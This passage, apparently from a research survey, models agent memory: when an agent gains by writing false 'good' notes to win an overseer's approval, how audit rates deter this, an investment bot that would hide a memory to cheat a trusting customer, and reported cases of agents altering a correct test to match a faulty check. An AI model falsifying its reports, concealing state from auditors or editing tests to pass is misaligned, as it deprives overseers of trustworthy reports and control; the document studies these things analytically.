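The threshold stays at 1 as long as bad results are no more common than good ones. If the result is bad with probability 0.8, the later self can redo the work without reading the note and be right 80% of the time. A true note then adds less value, and honesty is worthwhile only if v exceeds 4.

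If the agent had a second record that only its later self reads, it could earn the approval and still take the correct step, for a total of 1 + v. This record would be worth 0.3 when v is at least 1, and 0.3v when v is less than 1. The free-memory argument applies to the agent's utility, so it doesn't show that the overseer will get an honest report.

The overseer can make honesty more attractive by checking results. If it checks with probability c and withholds approval for a false "good", the agent does better by being honest when v exceeds 1 − c. With v at 0.5, the overseer has to check more than half the time. If it instead bases approval on the result rather than the note, honest notes are better by 0.3v for any positive v.

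Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar change for a system that recommends posts. A system rewarded for clicks may gain by changing users' opinions, so they propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences.

The example assumes that the overseer never changes its approval rule. An overseer who has to be more than 70% sure of a good result would stop approving once every note read "good". The best approval rule and the best write rule then depend on each other, so the modeler has to analyze a game.

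Hammond and colleagues analyze a game in which a firm sees a worker's education but not whether the worker is lazy. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. If the firm hired only graduates, both kinds of worker would go to university, so the firm couldn't use degrees to tell them apart. As with the false note, the sender loses too little by sending a misleading signal to be deterred.

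### When the environment can rewrite the memory

So far, false records have come mainly from the agent's own write rule. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) studies agents whose memory the environment can alter. These agents are based on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility given its full history.

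In the standard theory, the agent's history is always accurate. In Orseau and Ring's version, the environment supplies the agent's entire memory at each step and may have changed any part of it. The environment can't alter the agent's code, and at first the agent doesn't consider that its memory might be false.

An agent that acts deterministically can detect some false memories. It works out what it would have done after each recorded observation, and if the record shows a different action, the memory must be false.

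But Orseau and Ring prove that the environment can keep changing the memory and still pass this check. For example, it could let the memory grow by ten steps, delete the last five and change the latest remaining observation. That observation affects only actions the agent has yet to take, so the record still passes. After 100 steps, the environment has altered the memory ten times, and the agent remembers only about 50 steps.

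An agent with a reliable clock could detect this trick, because its memory would be too short for the time elapsed. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that a clock isn't always enough. In some environments, an agent that maximizes reward or predictive accuracy eventually becomes predictable. The environment can then compute what the agent would have done in a different past, and replace one complete history with another any number of times.

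They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent can be deceived in this way only a limited number of times, because its experiments remain unpredictable. But they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out an environment that rewrites a true history with some simple transformation.

Orseau and Ring's third theorem concerns random behavior. An environment resets the agent's memory to the same content after each of its first two actions and records the second action. From then on, any other action earns a reward of 1, while repeating the recorded action earns nothing and resets the memory to the same content again. A deterministic agent always takes the same action when it has the same memory, so it never earns a reward. An agent that chooses among four actions at random avoids the recorded one three quarters of the time, for an average reward of 0.75. They give this average as one divided by the number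 of actions, which would be 0.25, but the theorem holds with either figure.

The first and third results conflict, because an agent can easily check a record against its own policy only if it is deterministic, but some environments reward randomness. Orseau and Ring leave open how a random agent could check its history. The check also wouldn't expose the notes that always read "good", because they are what the agent would have written.

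Orseau and Ring then consider an agent that knows its memory may be false and doesn't know how many steps have passed. It has to judge how likely each environment is to have produced its current memory. That likelihood depends on the agent's past actions, but it can't trust its record of them, so Orseau and Ring propose averaging over all the action sequences it could have taken.

Suppose the memory is a string of 20 ones. One environment always writes ones, and another copies the agent's actions, each of which is 0 or 1. Only one in about a million action sequences would make the copying environment produce this memory, so if the two environments are equally simple, the agent considers the copying one about a million times less likely. But an agent that always chooses 1 would get the same memory from both, and averaging over all action sequences doesn't account for this. Orseau and Ring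 acknowledge that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

All these results depend on environments that may be designed to deceive, so they show what is possible, not what is common. They also assume that the agent's code is safe. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further by studying agents whose computations the environment carries out.

### What researchers have observed in language-model agents

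The two-reader model predicts that an agent will falsify its notes if approval is worth more to it than the help a true note would give its later self. This assumes that the agent has found its best policy, and language-model agents may or may not behave this way.

Two laboratory documents from July 2026 neither support nor contradict the prediction, because their overall findings don't isolate what a model writes for its later self. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole task histories, which can help when an early action, such as a bad note, does harm only much later. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties.

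More direct evidence comes from two preprints on notes that models wrote after ordinary interactions. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user made a passing remark during a chat about something else, such as organizing a garage. The researchers checked whether the assistant's notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms. Across the five models tested, 78% to 100% of the notes did, compared with at most 5% when the user hadn't made the remark. All five thus recorded a passing remark as a lasting trait.

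The remark had a smaller effect on later answers. Only DeepSeek's model clearly left out more information than after the same chat without the remark, by 8 percentage points. With Gemini, even the chat without the remark raised the share of answers with missing information from 16% to 27%, so much of the harm came from simply having an earlier chat and its notes.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) shows agents applying notes from harmless tasks too broadly. After a user asked for blunt criticism, one agent wrote a note that later led it to mark down a mathematical proof that human graders had given full marks. Another agent was given a faulty fraud check and a correct test that exposed the fault. With any of six notes from earlier tasks, it changed the test to match the faulty check, whereas without memory it kept the test's expected values in all 12 sessions.

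These agents did worse with a note than without one. By the free-memory argument, this cannot happen to an agent that makes optimal use of its memory. But their notes came from ordinary chats and harmless tasks, so the errors are better evidence of careless generalization than of falsification for gain. Evidence of falsification would require notes that become less accurate as the reward for a favorable report increases.

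## When an agent gains by forgetting

When storage is free, an agent can gain by forgetting only if some other condition of the free-memory argument fails. Its preferences may change between writing a memory and acting on it, other agents may change their behavior because they know what it remembers, or a later decision-maker may use the record badly. *Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* similarly separates people who avoid information because they lack self-control from people who avoid it because having it would send a signal to others.

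An agent that would gain by forgetting may be unable to forget. It may remember deciding to forget, or infer the decision from a gap in its records, and other agents may infer it too.

### An indulgence with an unknown cost

*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) studies an agent deciding whether to consume something that will harm it later by an unknown amount. The agent can learn the amount for free, but its preferences are time-inconsistent, and it can't bind its later selves. In some equilibria, it stops learning before it knows the amount. Carrillo and Mariotti call this strategic ignorance and show that all such equilibria are better for the agent's successive selves than learning everything.

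Suppose an indulgence gives 1 unit of pleasure immediately and causes either 1.5 or 3.5 units of harm later, with equal probability. The later self, who makes the choice, counts future harm at half its size. The earlier self weighs the pleasure and the harm equally because both lie in its future.

| What the later self knows | Cost as it feels to the later self | Choice | Value to the earlier self |
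|---|---|---|---|
| The cost is 1.5 | 0.75 | Indulge | −0.5 |
| The cost is 3.5 | 1.75 | Abstain | 0 |
| Only the odds | 1.25 | Abstain | 0 |

As the earlier self values the outcomes, an informed later self gets −0.25 on average and an uninformed one gets 0. This example violates the condition that preferences stay fixed. The later self could ignore the information and abstain, but it doesn't want to.

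Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, divide the value of information into a gain from better choices and a loss from weaker self-control. The example has only the loss, because the earlier self never wants to indulge. Suppose instead that the cost is still 3.5 half the time but is otherwise either 0.5 or 1.5. The earlier self then gains 0.5 from knowing the cost when it is 0.5 and loses 0.5 when it is 1.5. Ignorance is better only if a cost of 1.5 is more likely than a cost of 0.5.

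For ignorance to help the earlier self, the later self must also abstain when uninformed. If it would indulge instead, knowing the cost can only help the earlier self. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment in which 58% of people ignored free information about the calories in a meal, and those at risk then ate significantly more. They made this choice just before eating, so ignorance served as an excuse to indulge.

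The agent can choose this kind of ignorance without hiding the choice from its later self. A later self that remembers refusing to look still expects a cost of 2.5, so it still abstains. But it will look up the cost if it can do so for free, because the information is worth 0.125 to it. The earlier self therefore has to put the information out of reach. In a longer series of choices, the current self may decline to look even when it can, because its successors would also know whatever it learned.

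### Forgetting what one has already read

An agent that has already read the answer has a harder problem. In Bénabou and Tirole's model of selective memory, the earlier self can change the probability that the later self will remember a piece of news, for instance by avoiding reminders or throwing out a record. The agent can lose memories but not invent them, and the later self knows that it tends to forget selectively.

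Let q be the probability that there was no unwelcome news, and λ the probability that the agent remembers unwelcome news if there was any. When the later self remembers nothing, Bayes' rule gives the probability that there was nothing to remember:

reliability = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ))

If the agent always remembers, the reliability is 1. If it always forgets, the reliability is q, and the later self learns nothing from the absence of a memory.

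In the indulgence example, the unwelcome news is a report that the cost is only 1.5, because it encourages the later self to indulge. Suppose the agent gets no report when the cost is 3.5. A later self that remembers no report abstains if it thinks the chance of a 3.5 cost is above one in four. The table shows the earlier self's average payoff in equilibrium, assuming forgetting is free.

| Chance that the cost is 3.5 | Always remembers | Free to forget | Difference |
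|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.3 | −0.35 | 0 | +0.35 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.45 | −0.70 | −0.25 |

In the first two rows, the later self's suspicion doesn't reduce the gain. The later self knows that its missing memory means nothing, but it still abstains because of the original odds.

In the last two rows, the ability to forget makes the agent worse off. If the later self took a missing report as a sign of high cost, the earlier self would forget every report. The later self therefore doesn't draw that inference, and it indulges even when the cost really is 3.5. Forgetting only some reports would be better, but the earlier self can't commit to that. It would do better with a rule like Charles Darwin's, which Bénabou and Tirole quote. Darwin immediately wrote down every fact that went against his results, because he had found that he forgot such facts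 more easily than favorable ones.

Bénabou and Tirole also consider a later self that only partly allows for its own forgetting. They multiply the term (1 − q)(1 − λ) by a number from 0 (a naive agent) to 1 (a fully rational one). With a 0.2 chance of the high cost, the later self still abstains if that number is below 0.75. So the loss in the third row requires a fairly self-aware agent.

The gains in the first two rows depend on the high cost leaving no record. If either cost produces a report and deleting it takes even slight effort, the earlier self will keep a report of 3.5, because it does no harm. A missing report can then only mean 1.5, so the later self indulges and the gain disappears. To benefit, the agent has to delete the report whichever cost it shows, which requires a rule set before reading it that can't be changed afterwards.

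### Getting trapped in forgetting

Bénabou and Tirole apply their model mainly to self-confidence. A person who doubts their ability may give up on tasks that their earlier self wanted them to attempt, so the earlier self has a reason to forget failures. The same person may settle into either honesty or denial about those failures, depending on what they expect of themselves.

For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds at a task. Its chance of success is either 0.4 or 0.8, with equal probability, and it gets a bad report if the chance is 0.4. The effort required is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The agent's later self counts the reward at 70% of its value, so it attempts the task only if the effort required is less than 0.7 times the chance of success it believes it has.

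If the later self expects honest records, it takes a missing report to mean that its chance is 0.8 and accepts any effort up to 0.56. For an agent whose real chance is 0.4, accepting any effort above 0.4 is a mistake. The agent therefore remembers the bad report, because forgetting it would lower its expected payoff by 0.0056.

If the later self expects forgetting, it puts the chance at 0.6 when a report is missing and accepts efforts only up to 0.42. The risk of overconfidence is then small, so forgetting the report raises the expected payoff by 0.007, and the agent forgets.

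Both patterns sustain themselves, but the agent earns more on average if it always remembers (0.182) than if it always forgets (0.164). The difference comes from the times when its chance really is 0.8. A forgetful agent can't be sure there was no bad news, so it turns down worthwhile efforts.

When all levels of effort are equally likely, as here, forgetting all bad news is always worse than remembering it. Bénabou and Tirole show that forgetting can leave the agent better off on average if high levels of effort are rare enough. If the later self values the reward at half, this requires each level of effort to be less than an eighth as likely as the level half its size.

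### A game in which recall hurts both players

Even an agent with fixed preferences can gain by forgetting if someone else is deciding whether to trust it. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, describe an investment bot called Bobble that offers a customer, Alice, a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small compensation. If it cooperates, it gains access to her money and can cooperate or cheat again. With the small amount in their game set at 0.1, the payoffs are:

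| What happens | Bobble | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bobble cheats in the trial | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bobble cooperates, then cheats | 3 | 0 |
| Bobble cooperates twice | 2 | 1 |

If Bobble can remember whether the trial is over, it will cooperate in the trial and then take the money. Alice expects this and walks away, so Bobble gets 0 and Alice gets 0.1.

If Bobble can't tell the trial from the real investment, it has to use the same rule for both. When it cooperates with probability p each time, its expected payoff is 2p² + 3p(1 − p), or 3p − p², which is highest when p is 1. Alice can therefore trust it, and Bobble earns 2 while Alice earns 1. With recall, Bobble would earn 2 less and Alice 0.9 less.

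Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by the payoff without it. In Bobble, the player gets 0 with perfect recall and 2 without it, so the value of recall is zero. For a single player who plays optimally, it is never below 1.

Forgetting doesn't guarantee cooperation. If running off with the money paid 6 instead of 3, a forgetful Bobble would cooperate only 75% of the time at each decision. Alice would still trust it, but she would earn about 0.61 instead of 1. With the other payoffs unchanged, Bobble cooperates every time only if running off pays 4 or less.

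Bobble also can't get the benefit by promising to ignore its memory, because once Alice trusts it, using the memory raises its payoff from 2 to 3. For the same reason, it would install a hidden memory if it could. Alice would anticipate this and walk away, so Bobble gains from forgetting only if she can verify it.

Suppose an auditor inspects Bobble with probability k, and Alice walks away if the auditor finds a hidden memory. Bobble then earns 3(1 − k) with a hidden memory, so it does better without one if k is above one third. The auditor should also look for clues that could replace the memory, such as a clock or an account balance from which Bobble might infer that the trial is over.

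Taneva and Wiseman, in *Strategic ignorance and information design*, study agents that can publicly commit to not looking at private information. They find that an information designer who overlooks that they can do this may get an outcome very different from the intended one, even when trying to help the agents.

Designers can build such a commitment into an artificial agent. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, give the example of testing an agent in simulation before using it in the real world, where it has to act without knowing how it acted in the simulation. They also mention a driving assistant that has to judge drivers' skill but isn't allowed to store information about them.

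An agent made forgetful for the sake of trust may do worse at other tasks. In another game that Berker and colleagues describe, an agent earns 1 if it chooses left for the first half of the rounds and right for the second half, and nothing otherwise. An agent with recall always succeeds, but one that can't tell the rounds apart can do no better than choosing at random, which succeeds one time in 16 over four rounds.

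### How to draw a forgetful player

To show a forgotten decision in an influence diagram, the modeler leaves out the arrow from that decision to the next one. Bobble has also forgotten whether it has already chosen, which shows only in the rule nodes that *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* uses:

- A forgetful player has a separate rule node for each decision, so it can follow one rule at the first decision and another at the second.
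- An absent-minded player has one rule node with arrows to both decisions. Each arrow stands for a separate draw from the same rule, so a random rule can produce different actions.

Bobble therefore has one rule node, with arrows to the trial decision and the investment decision. Two decisions can share a rule only if they offer the same actions and the same possible observations. To give Bobble recall, the modeler replaces the shared node with two rule nodes and draws an arrow from the first decision to the second. An arrow from Bobble's rule to Alice's shows that her best choice depends on how Bobble will behave. Bobble's memory affects her trust through this dependence.

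The same paper has an example in which forgetting hurts. In a game of matching pennies, a player chooses heads or tails in advance and has to confirm the choice on the day. If the two choices differ, the player loses. With a stake of 1, a player who remembers the first choice can break even on average by choosing at random and then confirming. A forgetful player who chooses at random both times contradicts the first choice half the time, and can't guarantee an average better than −0.5. A forgetful player who always chooses the same side avoids contradictions, but the opponent can exploit the pattern.

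The forgetful player could solve this by tossing a coin before the game and letting both decisions depend on the result. In the diagram, the toss becomes an extra node with an arrow to each decision. Tewolde and colleagues, who describe the same problem as a soccer penalty, point out that using the toss in this way amounts to a form of memory, so a modeler who wants to study real forgetting should leave that node out.

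### When the reader uses its memory badly

The last condition that can fail is that the agent uses its memory optimally. An agent that improves one rule at a time may do worse with memory, even with no other players and fixed preferences. In a small game of a kind described by Berker and colleagues, an agent chooses left or right twice. The payoff is 1 for left then left, 0.1 for right then left, and 0 for any sequence ending in right.

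Without memory, the agent has one rule for its second choice. Left is always better there, and once the agent learns this, left is also better at the first choice, so it earns 1. With memory, it has separate rules for after going left and after going right. Suppose it goes right and then left, but would go right again after going left first. It earns 0.1. Changing only the first choice would lower this to 0, and changing only the rule for after going left has no effect, because the agent never gets there. Berker and colleagues rule out such outcomes by requiring the rules to make sense even if the agent occasionally takes every action. A learning agent can avoid them by exploring.

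An agent can also trust a record for too long. Suppose an agent notes where a user works, and each week the note has a 5% chance of becoming permanently wrong. Without the note, the agent would check a public profile that is right 60% of the time.

| Age of the note | Chance that it is still right | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 95% | Note |
| 5 weeks | 77% | Note |
| 9 weeks | 63% | Note |
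| 10 weeks | 59.9% | Profile |
| 20 weeks | 36% | Profile |

An agent that uses its memory optimally would check the note's date and switch to the profile after ten weeks, so it would lose nothing by keeping the note. But an agent that always believes its notes does better if software deletes them at ten weeks. At 20 weeks, deletion raises its accuracy from 36% to 60%.

Language models are often closer to the second kind of agent. Zhang and colleagues' untrained model did better when it was given only its most recent text. In *The Memory Trap* and *Remembered as Brief*, notes from earlier tasks and chats made some models' later work worse.

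These experiments are good evidence that irrelevant or overgeneralized memories cause harm, but weaker evidence that stale ones do, because the notes hadn't gone out of date. To measure the harm from stale memories, a researcher would have to change a fact after the agent records it, then compare agents that keep the note, delete it, or see its date.

Unlike the later self in the indulgence example, a reader that misuses its notes can know that something is missing and still benefit, because software that deletes notes after ten weeks does so regardless of what they say. But if the model that misuses the notes also decides what to delete, it may judge a note's value as badly as it uses the note. A fixed age limit avoids this, but it also deletes facts that never change. If the note recorded the user's birthplace and the profile were again right 60% of the time, the ten-week limit would lower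 the agent's accuracy from 100% to 60%.

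## How to test whether a memory model is right

A value of memory calculated from a diagram applies to a real agent only if the agent stores its information where the diagram shows it. A high success rate doesn't establish that it does. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) trained two agents on a task much like the corridor. Both reached the correct end in at least 97% of runs, but only one had an internal memory.

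Suppose someone claims that the corridor agent turns correctly because one reliable bit stores the signal. The claim makes a prediction for each of five tests:

| Test | Prediction | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the bit before the junction | The score falls from 1 to 0.5 | The score stays well above 0.5 |
| Swap the bits of a left run and a right run | Both agents turn the wrong way | Either agent still turns correctly |
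| Retrain the agent with no bit | The best score is 0.5 | The agent scores more than 0.5 |
| Lengthen the corridor | The score stays at 1 | The score falls with distance |
| Flip the bit halfway along | The agent walks on as usual, then turns the wrong way | The agent turns correctly, or walks differently |

### Erasing the memory

If an agent does just as well after a researcher erases its memory, it either ignores the memory or has the information somewhere else. If it does worse, the result is harder to interpret. The agent may have needed the erased information, or it may have failed because it never encountered an empty memory in training.

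A researcher can check part of this by removing the agent's memory and putting the same memory back. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) did this in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, using two simulated robots that had to return a block to the tray it came from. With their memory restored, the robots succeeded in 95 of 96 runs, so the procedure itself did almost no harm. When the researchers instead cleared one robot's memory, it succeeded in 11 of 48 runs, about as often as it would by guessing among the four trays.

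Erasing one store measures only what that store adds to everything else the agent can see. For example, Luo and colleagues emptied their agent's memory files but left its other files in place, so in software repair the agent could still read its own changes to the code.

### Swapping memories

Swapping the contents of an agent's memory avoids the problem of giving it an unfamiliar empty one. *StreamFlow* (2026), a paper on video models, explains that the agent still has a memory of the same size, but the contents no longer match its situation. If the agent uses the memory, its behavior should follow the new contents.

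Zhang and colleagues gave each robot the history of a run in which the block had come from a different tray. Neither robot returned any block correctly, and in all 96 runs the robot headed for the tray in that history. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in the success rate, because it shows what information the memory held.

A test should check whether the memory leads to correct choices as well as whether it changes behavior. In a stricter test, the researchers built pairs of histories that ended with the same camera images, arm position and instruction. They ran the robot from that point with each memory, using the same random seeds. On the block-return task, switching the memory changed the robot's movements in all 64 pairs, and the robot chose the correct tray 72.9% of the time. But it chose correctly with both memories on all three seeds in only 20 pairs.

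In another task, the robot had to swap two blocks among three trays. The memory again changed its movements in every pair, but never changed which tray it headed for. The robot had completed 19 of 20 ordinary attempts at this task, so neither its success rate nor the change in its movements would have revealed the problem.

The researcher also has to wait long enough before judging the result. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the memory early in a run, the next few movements didn't favor any tray, but the robot later went to the remembered one every time. On a physical robot, changing the random seed altered the planned movements almost nine times as much as swapping the memory did. The researcher therefore needs to compare a swap with repeated runs that use the same memory.

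### Changing the budget or the delay

A memory model predicts an upper limit on what an agent can earn with a given amount of memory. On the ring of 16 positions, no agent can earn more than 6.4 with three bits or 10 with four. If a three-bit agent earns 8, it must have information that the model leaves out. If it earns 5, the model may still be right, because training may have failed to find the best rules.

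The researcher should retrain the agent at each memory size, since an agent trained with a large memory may use a small one badly. Luo and colleagues retrained their agent with only the progress file that the software requires, and it succeeded in 41.8% of tasks, compared with 54.4% when it could also keep other notes. This result supports the claim that the other notes help, but the restriction changed both how much the agent could store and how it could organize its notes.

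A longer delay tests whether the agent preserves what it wrote. The fact must not reappear during the delay, as it did in Shen and Li's first cooking experiment. The delay should also be longer than those in training, because a leaky network can pass at 10 steps and fail at 35. The researcher can check that an agent with the full history still succeeds, to rule out that the task itself has become harder.

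If the corridor bit flips with probability 0.1 at each step, the score should be 0.90 after one step, 0.66 after five and 0.55 after ten. A score of 0.80 after ten steps would mean the agent has another record of the signal. For an agent that repeatedly summarizes its notes, the prediction depends on which fact it must remember as well as the delay. In Du's example, a rare instruction never to call the production database directly survives the first summary but is gone by the third.

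### Corrupting one entry

Changing a single memory entry shows which later choices depend on it. For example, a researcher could change the phone case's color in the shopping agent's notes from black to gray, then check whether the agent retrieves the note, searches for gray cases, buys one, and copies the error into new notes.

If the agent still buys black, it either doesn't use the note or has another record of the color. If it also changes the delivery address, the entries are not as separate as the diagram shows.

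Zhang and colleagues come close to this test with a robot whose memory consists of 30 recent observations and one longer-lasting record, the anchor. They cleared the whole memory and let the robot continue. The recent observations soon filled up again correctly, but the robot saved a new anchor from the wrong moment, which left the anchor as the only faulty entry. On the block-exchange task, the results were:

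| Memory | Successful runs out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Never cleared | 26 |
| Cleared, with the faulty anchor left in place | 6 |
| Cleared, with the original anchor restored later | 20 |
| Cleared, with the whole memory rebuilt later | 20 |

Restoring the anchor helped as much as rebuilding everything, so the useful information the robot had lost was in the anchor. Neither repair brought the robot back to 26 successes, perhaps because it had already acted on the faulty memory for 30 or 90 commands.

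### Memory held outside the node

When an agent passes a test that it should fail, the information may be somewhere the modeler didn't think of as memory:

- The agent may have left a mark in the environment, such as an open door or an object it moved.
- A file made for another purpose may contain the fact. A saved product page, for example, shows the color of a phone case.
- An earlier action may mention it. If the agent searched for "black phone case" and that command is still in its context, erasing its notes doesn't remove the color.
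- The model's weights may contain it from training. The researcher can test for this with invented facts, which no training data could have included. If the weights continue to change while the agent is in use, they need a memory node of their own.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formally define such marks in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. An artifact is an observation that guarantees the agent saw some other particular thing earlier. For example, a reader who folds a page corner to mark her place knows, when she sees the fold, that she has already seen the page unfolded. They prove that at least one observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without making the history worse for predicting the next observation. The agent doesn't have to have made the mark itself.

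Martin and colleagues measure how much memory the environment supplies by comparing agents in two versions of the same world, one with the marks and one without. Their agents learned to find a goal on a grid and chose each move from the current view alone. An agent with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path on the floor earned more reward than an agent with 64 weights per action and no path. But a ready-made path guides even an agent that has never walked it, so it is closer to a signpost than to a memory.

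In a better test, the agent left its own trail, which gradually faded. An agent with 256 weights and a trail did at least as well as a larger agent without one, but the result was statistically significant only at 256 weights.

### An agent that leaves a crate behind

Suppose the corridor agent starts next to a crate. It pushes the crate against the left wall after a left signal and against the right wall after a right signal. At the junction, it can see the crate and turns toward that side. A modeler whose diagram includes only the memory bit expects erasing the bit to lower the score to 0.5, but the score stays at 1.

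The modeler can correct the diagram in three steps:

1. Add a chance node for the crate's position at the junction.
2. Draw an arrow to it from the agent's first action, the push. That action already has an arrow from the signal.
3. Draw an arrow from the crate's position to the turn, because the agent sees the crate when it chooses.

The signal now affects the turn through the push and the crate. The crate works as a second one-bit memory, and pushing it writes to that memory. If other people might move the crate, its table should include the probability that they do.

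The new diagram shows what information the agent could use, but not what it does use. Here is how three different agents would score:

| Test | Uses only the bit | Uses only the crate | Uses the crate, or the bit if there is no crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Erase the bit | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the crate | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Erase the bit and remove the crate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
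| Move the crate to the other wall | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third agent does just as well after losing either one of its two records, so a researcher who tests them one at a time might conclude that it needs no memory. By the usual subtraction, each record adds nothing if the agent has the other, but the two together add 0.5. To model an agent that really forgets, the modeler has to remove both the bit and the arrow from the crate to the turn.

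In the experiment by Déletang and colleagues, the agent without internal memory used its position to remember which way to turn. It saw a patch of grass or sand that indicated the correct direction, then walked along the wall on that side. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, its success rate fell from 99% to 11% after grass and from 98% to 0.4% after sand. An agent that was guessing would have been right about half the time, so this one was following the wall. The agent with internal memory still reached the correct end in 99.6% of runs after a push.

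### How much observation error a small controller can tolerate

For a small finite-state controller and a known model, a researcher can calculate the effect of errors instead of running the agent. In April 2026, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, introduced a method for finding the largest observation error that keeps the loss within a chosen limit:

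1. Calculate the controller's value in the original model and choose the largest acceptable loss.
2. Pick a trial error δ. Consider every model whose observation probabilities differ from the original ones by at most δ, without allowing observations that were impossible before.
3. Find the controller's lowest value across all these models.
4. If the loss is acceptable, try a larger δ, and otherwise a smaller one. Halve the remaining range each time.

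The search works because a larger δ only adds models to the set, so the lowest value can never rise.

In one version of the method, the errors depend only on the hidden state and the action. In the second, they can also depend on the agent's history. Kraske and colleagues prove that the second version can be computed by letting the errors vary with the controller's memory state, without checking an endless number of histories. The second version is much easier to compute than the first, and its tolerance is never larger, so it is safe to use instead.

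The table shows the largest tolerable change in any observation probability when errors can depend on history:

| Problem | For a 5% loss | For a 25% loss | For an 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 | 0.0469 |
| Crying baby | 0.0268 | 0.1405 | 0.4980 |
| Rock sampling on a 5 × 5 grid | 0.1413 | 0.7063 | Any change |

In the Tiger problem, the agent listens to find out which of two doors hides a tiger, then opens the other one. In the standard version, each sound is right 85% of the time, and the best controller opens a door once it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If the sounds are right only 84.69% of the time, the controller's value falls from 19.4 to 18.4. Such a small error matters because the reward is −100 for opening the wrong door and only 10 for opening the right one. In the rock-sampling problem, even the worst possible errors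 reduce the value by only 35%.

The method took 31 minutes on a problem with 16,385 hidden states and a controller with 47 memory states. If a sensor's measured error is within the calculated tolerance but the agent loses more than the limit, another part of the model must be wrong, such as the transition probabilities or the controller's write rule.

The analysis covers errors in what the agent observes, not in what it has stored, but the same kind of search would work for both. If the acceptable loss is 5%, the agent can tolerate a 5% chance of a flipped bit in a one-step corridor, but only about 0.5% per step in a ten-step corridor.

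### What memory benchmarks measure

Researchers mostly evaluate the memory of language-model agents with benchmarks. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes several that score an agent's answers to questions about earlier conversations. LongMemEval, for example, tests whether the agent can find facts, combine them across sessions, reason about time, use updated information, and decline to answer when it doesn't know. BEAM extends the conversations to 10 million tokens.

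MemoryAgentBench also delivers its material over many turns. In a comparison by Luo and colleagues, neither it nor LongMemEval has tasks that continue across contexts, while MemoryArena does. The table gives some results from 2025 and 2026:

| Benchmark | What it scores | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | Answers about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens | 68.5% for CMI-Mem, 79.0% for Hindsight Memory-PRM |
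| MemoryAgentBench | Answers about long inputs that arrive in pieces | 0.59 for Mem-α, 0.50 for keyword search in the original text |
| MemoryArena | Tasks that depend on earlier sessions | Over 80% with an active memory, about 45% with a long context alone, according to Du |

The two systems tested on LongMemEval use different models, so the gap between their scores doesn't show which memory is better. Mem-α's score excludes questions on contradictory information.

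The MemoryArena comparison resembles the erasing test, but it replaces the agent's whole way of handling memory, so it can't show which stored facts mattered. The standard scores on LongMemEval and MemoryAgentBench don't involve swapping memories, corrupting a single entry, or fixing a memory budget. A history of 115,000 tokens fits in the context window of many current models, so they can answer without choosing what to store. BEAM's longer conversations increase the delay, but they also add more text to search, so either could cause a lower score.

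Some newer benchmarks come closer to the missing tests. HaluMem scores extraction, updating and answering separately, which helps show where an error began. MERIT, introduced in *When Does Memory Help?*, scores the agent's actions instead of its answers, and its hardest tasks check whether the agent acts on the latest value of a fact that has changed. STALE, cited in *MemTrace* (2026), tests whether agents can tell that a memory is no longer valid. *MemDerive* (2026) tests memory over changing data and cites two other recent benchmarks, LongMemEval-V2 and AMA-Bench.

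A researcher could add a memory swap to any of the question-answering benchmarks without writing new questions. Suppose one user lives in Lyon and another in Oslo. If the agent reads the first user's history but then gets the second user's memory, it should answer "Oslo" when asked where the user lives. If it still answers "Lyon", it is getting the city from somewhere other than the memory under test.
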